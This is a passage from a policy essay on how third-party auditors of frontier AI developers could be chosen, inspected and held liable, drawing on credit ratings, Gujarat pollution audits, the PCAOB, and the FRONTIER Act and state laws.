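The usual counterexample is credit rating, where issuers shopped for favourable ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, notes that the government had certified the rating agencies, as it would license IVOs. A strict agency lost business immediately, while any penalty for leniency came years later and was too small to threaten the firm. Scholl adds that the accountants of FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000.

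Revoking a licence would be a heavier penalty, but Weil doubts that governments could use it well. To tell when an IVO had been too lenient, an agency would need much of the expertise that IVOs are supposed to supply. He overstates the problem, because checking a sample of someone's work takes fewer experts than doing all of it. In Gujarat, for example, the engineers repeated only a fifth of the readings.

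Some IVO proposals would also protect certified developers from lawsuits. This protection gives developers a reason to seek certification voluntarily, but it also makes a certificate from a lenient IVO more valuable and gives developers less reason to take precautions the IVO doesn't require. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

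IVOs could still compete if a levy fund or insurers, rather than developers, hired them. They would then win business by being accurate, provided the fund or insurer could recognise accurate work. Developers would no longer be able to pick a verifier that suits their schedule or knows their product, but most of the benefits Fathom describes would remain.

### Connecticut and California

In spring 2026 Connecticut enacted a multi-year pilot. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, whose certification will help a company defend itself in court but won't fully shield it, according to AI Frontiers. With so few IVOs, the department could compare their work closely, but a company refused by one could still try up to four others.

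The original version of California's SB 813 went further. It would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by a private organisation that the state attorney general had accredited. Weil wrote in July 2026 that the bill had failed, but Governor Gavin Newsom signed a version of it on September 9, along with a companion law, AB 1405.

According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, SB 813 lets organisations apply for government recognition as IVOs, while AB 1405 requires everyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state from January 1, 2029. A registered auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not evaluate its own earlier work. Anyone who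 was responsible for the audited matters at the company must wait 12 months before joining the audit. These rules cover consulting and job moves, which the Illinois Act doesn't mention.

Neither California law requires a developer to have an audit, although under one of them an audit can help reduce liability. A developer that wants an audit still appears to choose and pay the auditor itself. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

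California may go further. On September 18 Newsom ordered officials to bring forward some of the deadlines by about a year. He also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the most advanced developers should have to accept evaluators inside their companies. Those evaluators would still depend on the developer if the developer could choose them.

### Is random assignment practical for AI?

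In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and any certified firm could measure pollution at almost any plant. AI has far fewer developers and auditors. If, for example, five organisations could audit a frontier developer properly but two of them already did consulting for it, a lottery could choose from only the other three.

Even a random draw among three auditors would help. If one of the three were lenient, the developer would have a one-in-three chance of getting it, instead of being free to hire it every year. But the draw would add little unpredictability, and the developer could try to stay on good terms with all three by offering them research contracts or early access to models. In such a small market, most of the benefit comes from taking the decision away from the developer. A regulator that assigned auditors by a fixed rota would get much the same benefit. A regulator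 that used its own judgement could match the auditor's skills to the developer, but it might also play favourites.

A developer should be able to object to an auditor with a genuine conflict of interest, such as one that works closely with a rival. If it could reject auditors without giving a reason, it would regain much of its power to choose. With four eligible auditors, one of them lenient, a developer that could reject two would raise its chance of getting the lenient one from 25% to 50%.

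Changing auditors every year would waste a lot of effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn the client's affairs, as one clearly would with a frontier developer. A three-year assignment with no immediate renewal would let the auditor learn the systems without having to please the developer to keep the job.

The lack of a common standard could undermine the scheme more than the small number of auditors. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that she always has to work with clients to define what counts as good performance. If an assigned auditor had to do the same, the developer could still influence the criteria, even though it no longer chose the auditor. And if every auditor used its own methods, a developer might pass or fail because of which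 auditor it was assigned. The regulator or fund would have to set common criteria before assigning auditors.

Auditors are scarce partly because few organisations can do every part of the job. A fund could instead draw an accounting firm from one list to examine records and a specialist evaluator from another to test the models. Four eligible accounting firms and three specialists would make 12 possible teams. Government evaluators could run the tests that require the most sensitive access.

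More organisations might also qualify if the work paid well. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed, largely because the new system paid better than the market. But two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of Gujarat's reform and did not adopt them. One reason, according to 3ie, was that they lacked existing auditors. A levy could first pay for training and trial audits. A regulator could assign auditors at first, then switch to a lottery once enough organisations qualify.

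## Who checks the auditors and what they stand to lose

Whoever chooses an auditor needs a way to tell good work from bad. In Gujarat, engineers checked the auditors by repeating a fifth of their readings. In the United States, a permanent regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects financial auditors, and investors who relied on a bad audit can sue them. The proposed FRONTIER Act would give the government some similar powers over AI verifiers but would protect the verifiers from almost all lawsuits.

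### How the PCAOB works

American accounting firms used to review one another's work. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to restore investors' confidence after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom (Accounting Today, *SEC targets auditing 'bad actors' with new enforcement team*). The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation under the SEC, which appoints its board and approves its budget. Listed companies and brokers must pay fees to support it, totaling $306 million in 2026 (Accounting Today, *SEC OKs slimmer budget and salaries for PCAOB*). These companies and brokers still choose their own auditors, but they can't withhold money from the body that inspects those auditors.

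The board has four main powers:

- Registration: a firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States.
- Standards: the board writes rules on how auditors gather evidence and how firms control the quality of their work.
- Inspection: its staff examine a selection of each firm's audits.
- Penalties: it can fine firms and individuals, bar people from auditing listed companies, and revoke a firm's registration.

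PCAOB inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. They choose most audits by risk and some at random (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). They read the working papers and question the audit team about any gaps. The firm then has 30 days to contest a draft report before the PCAOB publishes the final one. Criticisms of the firm's overall quality control stay private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. In September 2026 the PCAOB published such criticisms from two earlier reports because it was not satisfied with the fixes.

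A "Part I.A deficiency", the most serious kind of finding, usually means that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The client's accounts may still be correct, as the PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte. The table uses figures from Ho and Flook to show the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency at the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
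|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These percentages probably overstate how common poor audits are, because inspectors look for risky audits. Smaller firms tend to do worse. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB reported a rate of 39% in 2024. In 2025 inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

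### Doubts about the latest results

The combined rate for the four largest firms fell from 20% to 8% in a single year. George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, doubts that audits improved that fast. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that such a fall would happen by chance. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%.

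Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed. The four reports are dated across nine weeks, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date. EY's report came last and showed the steepest fall, and the PCAOB's chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY. Kramer admits he is speculating, because the law keeps the process secret. EY attributes the fall to a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. Inspectors may also have selected different kinds of audits, which would change the rate even if audit quality and the inspectors' strictness had stayed the same.

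In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that part. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million. The PCAOB planned to cut its staff by 47, to 817, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026*.

Penalties have fallen too. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed auditing cases in 2025 before the chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and five in the rest of the year. Enforcement may recover. In November 2026 the board divided its enforcement staff into five specialised units, including one called the Super Intelligence Unit, according to *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026).

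The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to look more at firms' quality-control systems and less at individual audits (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). He compares this to aviation, where the regulator checks an airline's maintenance records and internal processes instead of individual planes (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis plans overhaul of audit inspections to protect investors*). But American aviation inspectors also check individual aircraft, sometimes without notice. A good quality-control system protects every audit, including the ones nobody inspects, but a firm can have excellent written procedures that its auditors ignore. Logothetis has also suggested that his approach could lead to more individual inspections, because firms' own assessments would help inspectors find the risky audits.

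A new quality-control standard, QC 1000, takes effect on December 15, 2026. *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the SEC approved amendments to it in November. In June the PCAOB had proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

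### Whether inspections improve audits

The evidence that PCAOB inspections improve audits is fairly good, although none of it comes from a randomised experiment. Some countries have barred the PCAOB from inspecting local firms that audit companies listed in the United States. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared those firms with foreign firms that the PCAOB could inspect. The firms open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits.

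Gipper, Leuz and Maffett studied investors instead, in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020). Inspections began at different times for different audit firms, which let the researchers separate the effect of inspections from other changes in the market. Once a company's auditor came under inspection, the company's share price responded more strongly to surprising profit figures, apparently because investors found the figures more believable.

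Inspections may do more to change auditors' behaviour than to help clients choose an auditor. In *Auditing the Auditors* (2010), Lennox and Pittman found no sign that audit firms gained or lost clients depending on their PCAOB inspection reports. They noted that the public reports left out the quality-control weaknesses that the earlier peer reviews had disclosed.

AI verifiers would be harder to inspect than financial auditors. A PCAOB inspector can compare an audit with detailed standards, and sometimes the client later corrects its accounts, which can show that the audit missed an error. An inspector of AI audits could check whether an auditor ran the tests it described, but would have few agreed standards for judging whether those were the right tests.

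### How KPMG obtained the inspection list

An auditor can also improve its inspection results by finding out what the inspectors will look at. KPMG had done badly in inspections and wanted better results when, in 2015, it hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on inspections of the firm. He brought confidential documents with him, including a list of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine that year, and shared the information with senior colleagues.

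In 2016 and 2017 Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB, leaked newer lists to a former colleague who had moved to KPMG. He had missed a promotion and hoped for a job at the firm. KPMG staff used the 2016 list to re-review audits whose reports the firm had already signed. They could still change the working papers, because auditors had 45 days after a report to complete their files.

The scheme ended in early 2017, when a KPMG partner learned that an audit was on the latest list and reported the leak internally. KPMG told the regulators and dismissed several people. Prosecutors charged six people. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, partly because its auditors had also cheated on internal training tests.

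The extra work may have improved some of the listed audits, but it did nothing for the others. If the scheme had lasted, KPMG's deficiency rate could have fallen while most of its audits stayed the same. A regulator of AI verifiers could reduce this risk by choosing what to recheck at the last moment, after the verifier has locked its files, and by telling very few people what it chose. Both Sweet and Wada had a career reason to please KPMG, so the regulator could also make its inspectors wait before taking jobs with the firms they inspect.

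### What liability adds

The earlier condition for softening a finding was q × V > p × D. Inspections raise the chance of exposure (p), and lawsuits raise the auditor's loss if exposed (D). Lawsuits can also raise p, because a court can order an auditor to hand over its working papers.

Some evidence suggests that auditors respond to this threat. In 1995 Congress made it harder to bring federal securities lawsuits and generally limited auditors to paying their own share of investors' losses unless they had knowingly broken the law. In *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act* (2001), Geiger and Raghunandan found that after the change, auditors of companies that went bankrupt were less likely to have warned beforehand that the company might fail. Other things changed too in the late 1990s, so the new law may not explain the whole difference.

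Arthur Andersen shows how much an audit firm can lose. In 2000 it earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. When the SEC began investigating Enron in late 2001, Andersen staff destroyed large numbers of documents. Prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice in March 2002, and many clients left before the trial began. After a jury convicted it in June, Andersen agreed to stop auditing listed companies by the end of August. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States.

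Andersen's criminal fine was only $500,000. The firm lost its business because clients no longer wanted its audits and a convicted firm could not continue auditing listed companies. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but it was too late to revive the firm.

Andersen's collapse left four very large audit firms instead of five, which made severe penalties harder to use. In 2005 KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters, and prosecutors agreed to postpone the charge and eventually drop it if the firm paid $456 million and met other conditions. Many observers thought the prosecutors feared reducing the four firms to three. If only two or three organisations could assess frontier AI developers, a government would have the same reason to hesitate before penalising one of them severely.

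### When liability is too heavy

A catastrophe could cause damage far beyond any auditor's means. Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor earns $3 million a year from a developer and each year faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of owing $5 billion in damages. A global firm that could pay in full has an expected cost of $5 million a year, so it would do better to refuse the work. A small consultancy with $10 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is only $10,000 a year. Unlimited liability could therefore leave the work to the auditors with the fewest assets to lose.

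A small auditor could buy insurance, if any insurer would sell it. It could also ask the developer to cover its legal costs and damages, but then it would rely on its client to keep it solvent. The SEC considers such promises damaging to an auditor's independence.

Auditors who fear lawsuits may also write defensively. They can exclude difficult subjects from the scope, fill the report with warnings, or follow a checklist that will look good in court. Albert suspected that a similar fear led auditors to leave some conclusions out of the European platform audits.

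A legislature could instead cap an auditor's liability for ordinary mistakes but not for serious misconduct. Germany does this for auditors of listed companies. In 2021, after the payments company Wirecard collapsed, it raised the cap for ordinary negligence to €16 million and made liability for gross negligence unlimited. For AI audits, a cap of several times the annual fee would still hurt a careless auditor without forcing careful ones out of the market.

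### The FRONTIER Act's IVO regime

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, relies mainly on licensing. Section 5 requires a very large developer to hire a licensed verifier, or IVO, for an adequacy assessment in addition to its annual compliance audit. The duty starts a year after the government licenses the first IVO able to take on a client, so it might never start if nobody qualifies.

King, who supports the bill, points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion on AI and avoid the duty because it had no sales. He would apply the duty to any company that crosses either the revenue or the spending threshold.

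An applicant for an IVO licence would send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a plan covering its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it would get developers to correct problems. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that every part of the plan was adequate and that the applicant had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. Most IVOs would probably earn much of their income from that industry. The bill leaves later regulations to decide how much an IVO can earn from it and still count as independent.

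The IVO must judge whether the developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would have to estimate the benefits as well as the risk, and an optimistic estimate of future medical discoveries could justify a good deal of risk.

The developer must give the IVO prompt access to unredacted materials, staff and systems. The developer may impose security rules, but they must be "narrowly tailored." In its report, the IVO must describe any material limit on its access.

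**Reporting.** The IVO must report at least every six months, and more often if it thinks the risks require it. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This prevents the developer from holding back or renegotiating a finished report, although the bill does not stop an IVO from showing it a draft. The next steps have deadlines:

- Within 14 days of receiving the report, the developer tells the IVO how it will correct the problems.
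- Within seven more days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those corrections are enough.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If the IVO concludes that a favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to send a supplemental report. This rule could matter a good deal because developers often change their models within six months.

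The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can challenge a redaction as too broad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide and may read the full report in private. Researchers and journalists have no right to demand a review and can't obtain the government's copy through a freedom-of-information request.

**Referrals.** An IVO may report a developer's violations to the attorneys general. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then order the developer to stop developing or using the model. The first order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days unless the Secretary renews it. Ignoring an order could cost the developer $10 million a day.

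An IVO that sends such a referral may shut down its own client's main product. The 72-hour deadline applies only once the IVO has decided, so a reluctant IVO could put off deciding by continuing to ask for more tests.

### Losing the licence

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence after finding that the IVO misled the government in its plan, seriously departed from the plan, lost its independence or broke its duties under the Act. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence after finding that the IVO's methods are obsolete or that a model it verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. An IVO can keep its licence after such a model failure if it had reported the weakness and recommended adequate corrections, and the developer did not make them.

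That defence gives an IVO a strong reason to report the weaknesses it finds. It could also lead an IVO worried about later blame to list every minor fault, which would make the serious ones harder to see.

An IVO would have little else to lose. It could not normally be held liable for damage from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. People who were seriously injured, or whose family members were killed or seriously injured, could sue only over "willful misconduct", which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Owners of damaged property could not sue at all. The bill prohibits an IVO from knowingly misrepresenting its findings but sets fines only for developers. Other federal laws against lying to the government would still apply.

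This immunity would help new organisations enter the market, but it is much broader than a cap on damages. A careless IVO that honestly followed its approved plan would not be liable even for a disaster that a competent one would have prevented.

King argues that reputation will add to the pressure, because no developer wants an IVO known to be slow, incompetent or expensive. But a lenient IVO could also be fast, technically skilled and cheap, so a developer might find it attractive for those same reasons.

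### What could expose a bad assessment sooner

Waiting for a catastrophe would be a poor way to identify lenient IVOs. Suppose a carefully assessed developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a leniently assessed one has twice that chance. After ten years with one client each, the careful IVO would have about a 99% chance of a clean record and the lenient one about 98%, so their records would probably look the same.

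Under the bill, the Under Secretary can act before a disaster, since a verified model can fail to keep risk acceptable without having harmed anyone. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which would allow backchecks like those in Gujarat. But the bill does not set a number of repeat assessments or require a different IVO to carry them out, and an IVO that rechecked its own work would have a strong incentive to confirm it.

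Planted faults would measure an IVO's skill more clearly. With the developer's help, the government could hide harmless faults, such as a filter that ignores one group of users, in a test copy of the developer's systems and count how many the IVO finds. If a careful IVO misses 10% of such faults and a careless one misses 40%, then in a test with ten faults, the careful IVO would have about a 1% chance of missing four or more, and the careless one about a 62% chance. The test would be a weaker measure of an IVO's ability to find dangers that nobody had thought to plant.

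Incidents could also provide evidence about an IVO's work. The bill requires developers to report critical safety incidents, such as stolen model weights, within 72 hours. After each report, an official could check the IVO's last report to see whether it had examined the safeguard that failed. A good IVO will sometimes miss a problem, so a single incident should be grounds for an inquiry but not for revoking the IVO's licence. Two IVOs could also assess the same system separately, and the Under Secretary could investigate any serious difference between their findings.

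### New York's bill and other models

New York senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill in May 2026 to license the people who check compliance. New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which has an Assembly companion, A11636, would require each large developer to hire a verifier every year. Until 2029, a developer could choose any verifier as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. After that, it could use only a verifier accredited by the state, which would judge applicants on their technical and compliance expertise and their ability to deal with conflicts of interest.

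This would mainly be a compliance audit, but the bill would fix several weaknesses of the Illinois one. The verifier would report where a framework was too vague to check, whether the developer's redactions were legal, and whether the developer's public statements conflicted with the findings. The verifier would itself publish the summary. State officials could inspect the unredacted report and require the verifier's staff to wait before taking jobs with developers.

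The federal bill could block all this. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the limits on state law in the version introduced in July target statutes like those of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's November outline would preserve state laws that give more protection.

A professional register applies to individuals, so a doctor who loses a licence can't keep practising by moving to another hospital. An AI auditor whose firm loses its licence, however, might start a new firm. A register, such as the one California plans for AI auditors, is a safeguard only if someone investigates complaints and removes people for bad work.

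Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors. It could inspect and compare audits from every firm, which an official who approves plans in advance cannot do.

| Approach | Check before work starts | Check of finished work | What a bad auditor can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act licence | Approval of the IVO's plan and independence | Extra assessments, if the Under Secretary orders them | Its licence |
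| New York bill | Accreditation from 2029 | No inspections required, though officials may read reports | Its accreditation |
| Professional register | Qualifications or good standing | Usually only after a complaint | An individual's right to practise |
| PCAOB model | Registration of firms | Regular inspection of selected audits | Money, registration, and individuals' right to audit |

### Whether the government could run it

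The FRONTIER Act would give one new office many duties. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to write minimum rules for safety frameworks, rules for licensing IVOs, and criteria for deciding when a changed model or framework needs another review. The office would also judge the IVOs' methods, read incident reports and settle disputes over redactions. It would have the same trouble finding experts as any government evaluator.

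The bill creates the office in a single definition and gives it no budget or special powers to hire technical staff. According to King, an earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had a role in that draft's IVO regime. King wants Congress to fund the center anyway, so it can supply testing methods while other officials handle licences.

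Inspection might not need a huge staff. If six developers qualified, IVOs would have to produce at least 12 reports a year, and repeating a fifth of them would mean two or three extra assessments a year. Each would be a large technical project, but the PCAOB inspected 312 audits at just six firms in its 2025 cycle, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body.

Political control may be a harder problem than workload. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill gives the post no fixed term. The SEC replaced nearly all of the PCAOB's board members even though they serve staggered terms. Congress's own investigators would report to it each year on the IVO market and that market's independence from the AI industry, which could expose a regulator that had become too lenient. Congress could also fund inspections through a levy on developers, just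 as it created a levy to fund the PCAOB, but the current bill lets the Under Secretary charge fees only to cover the cost of registering developers.
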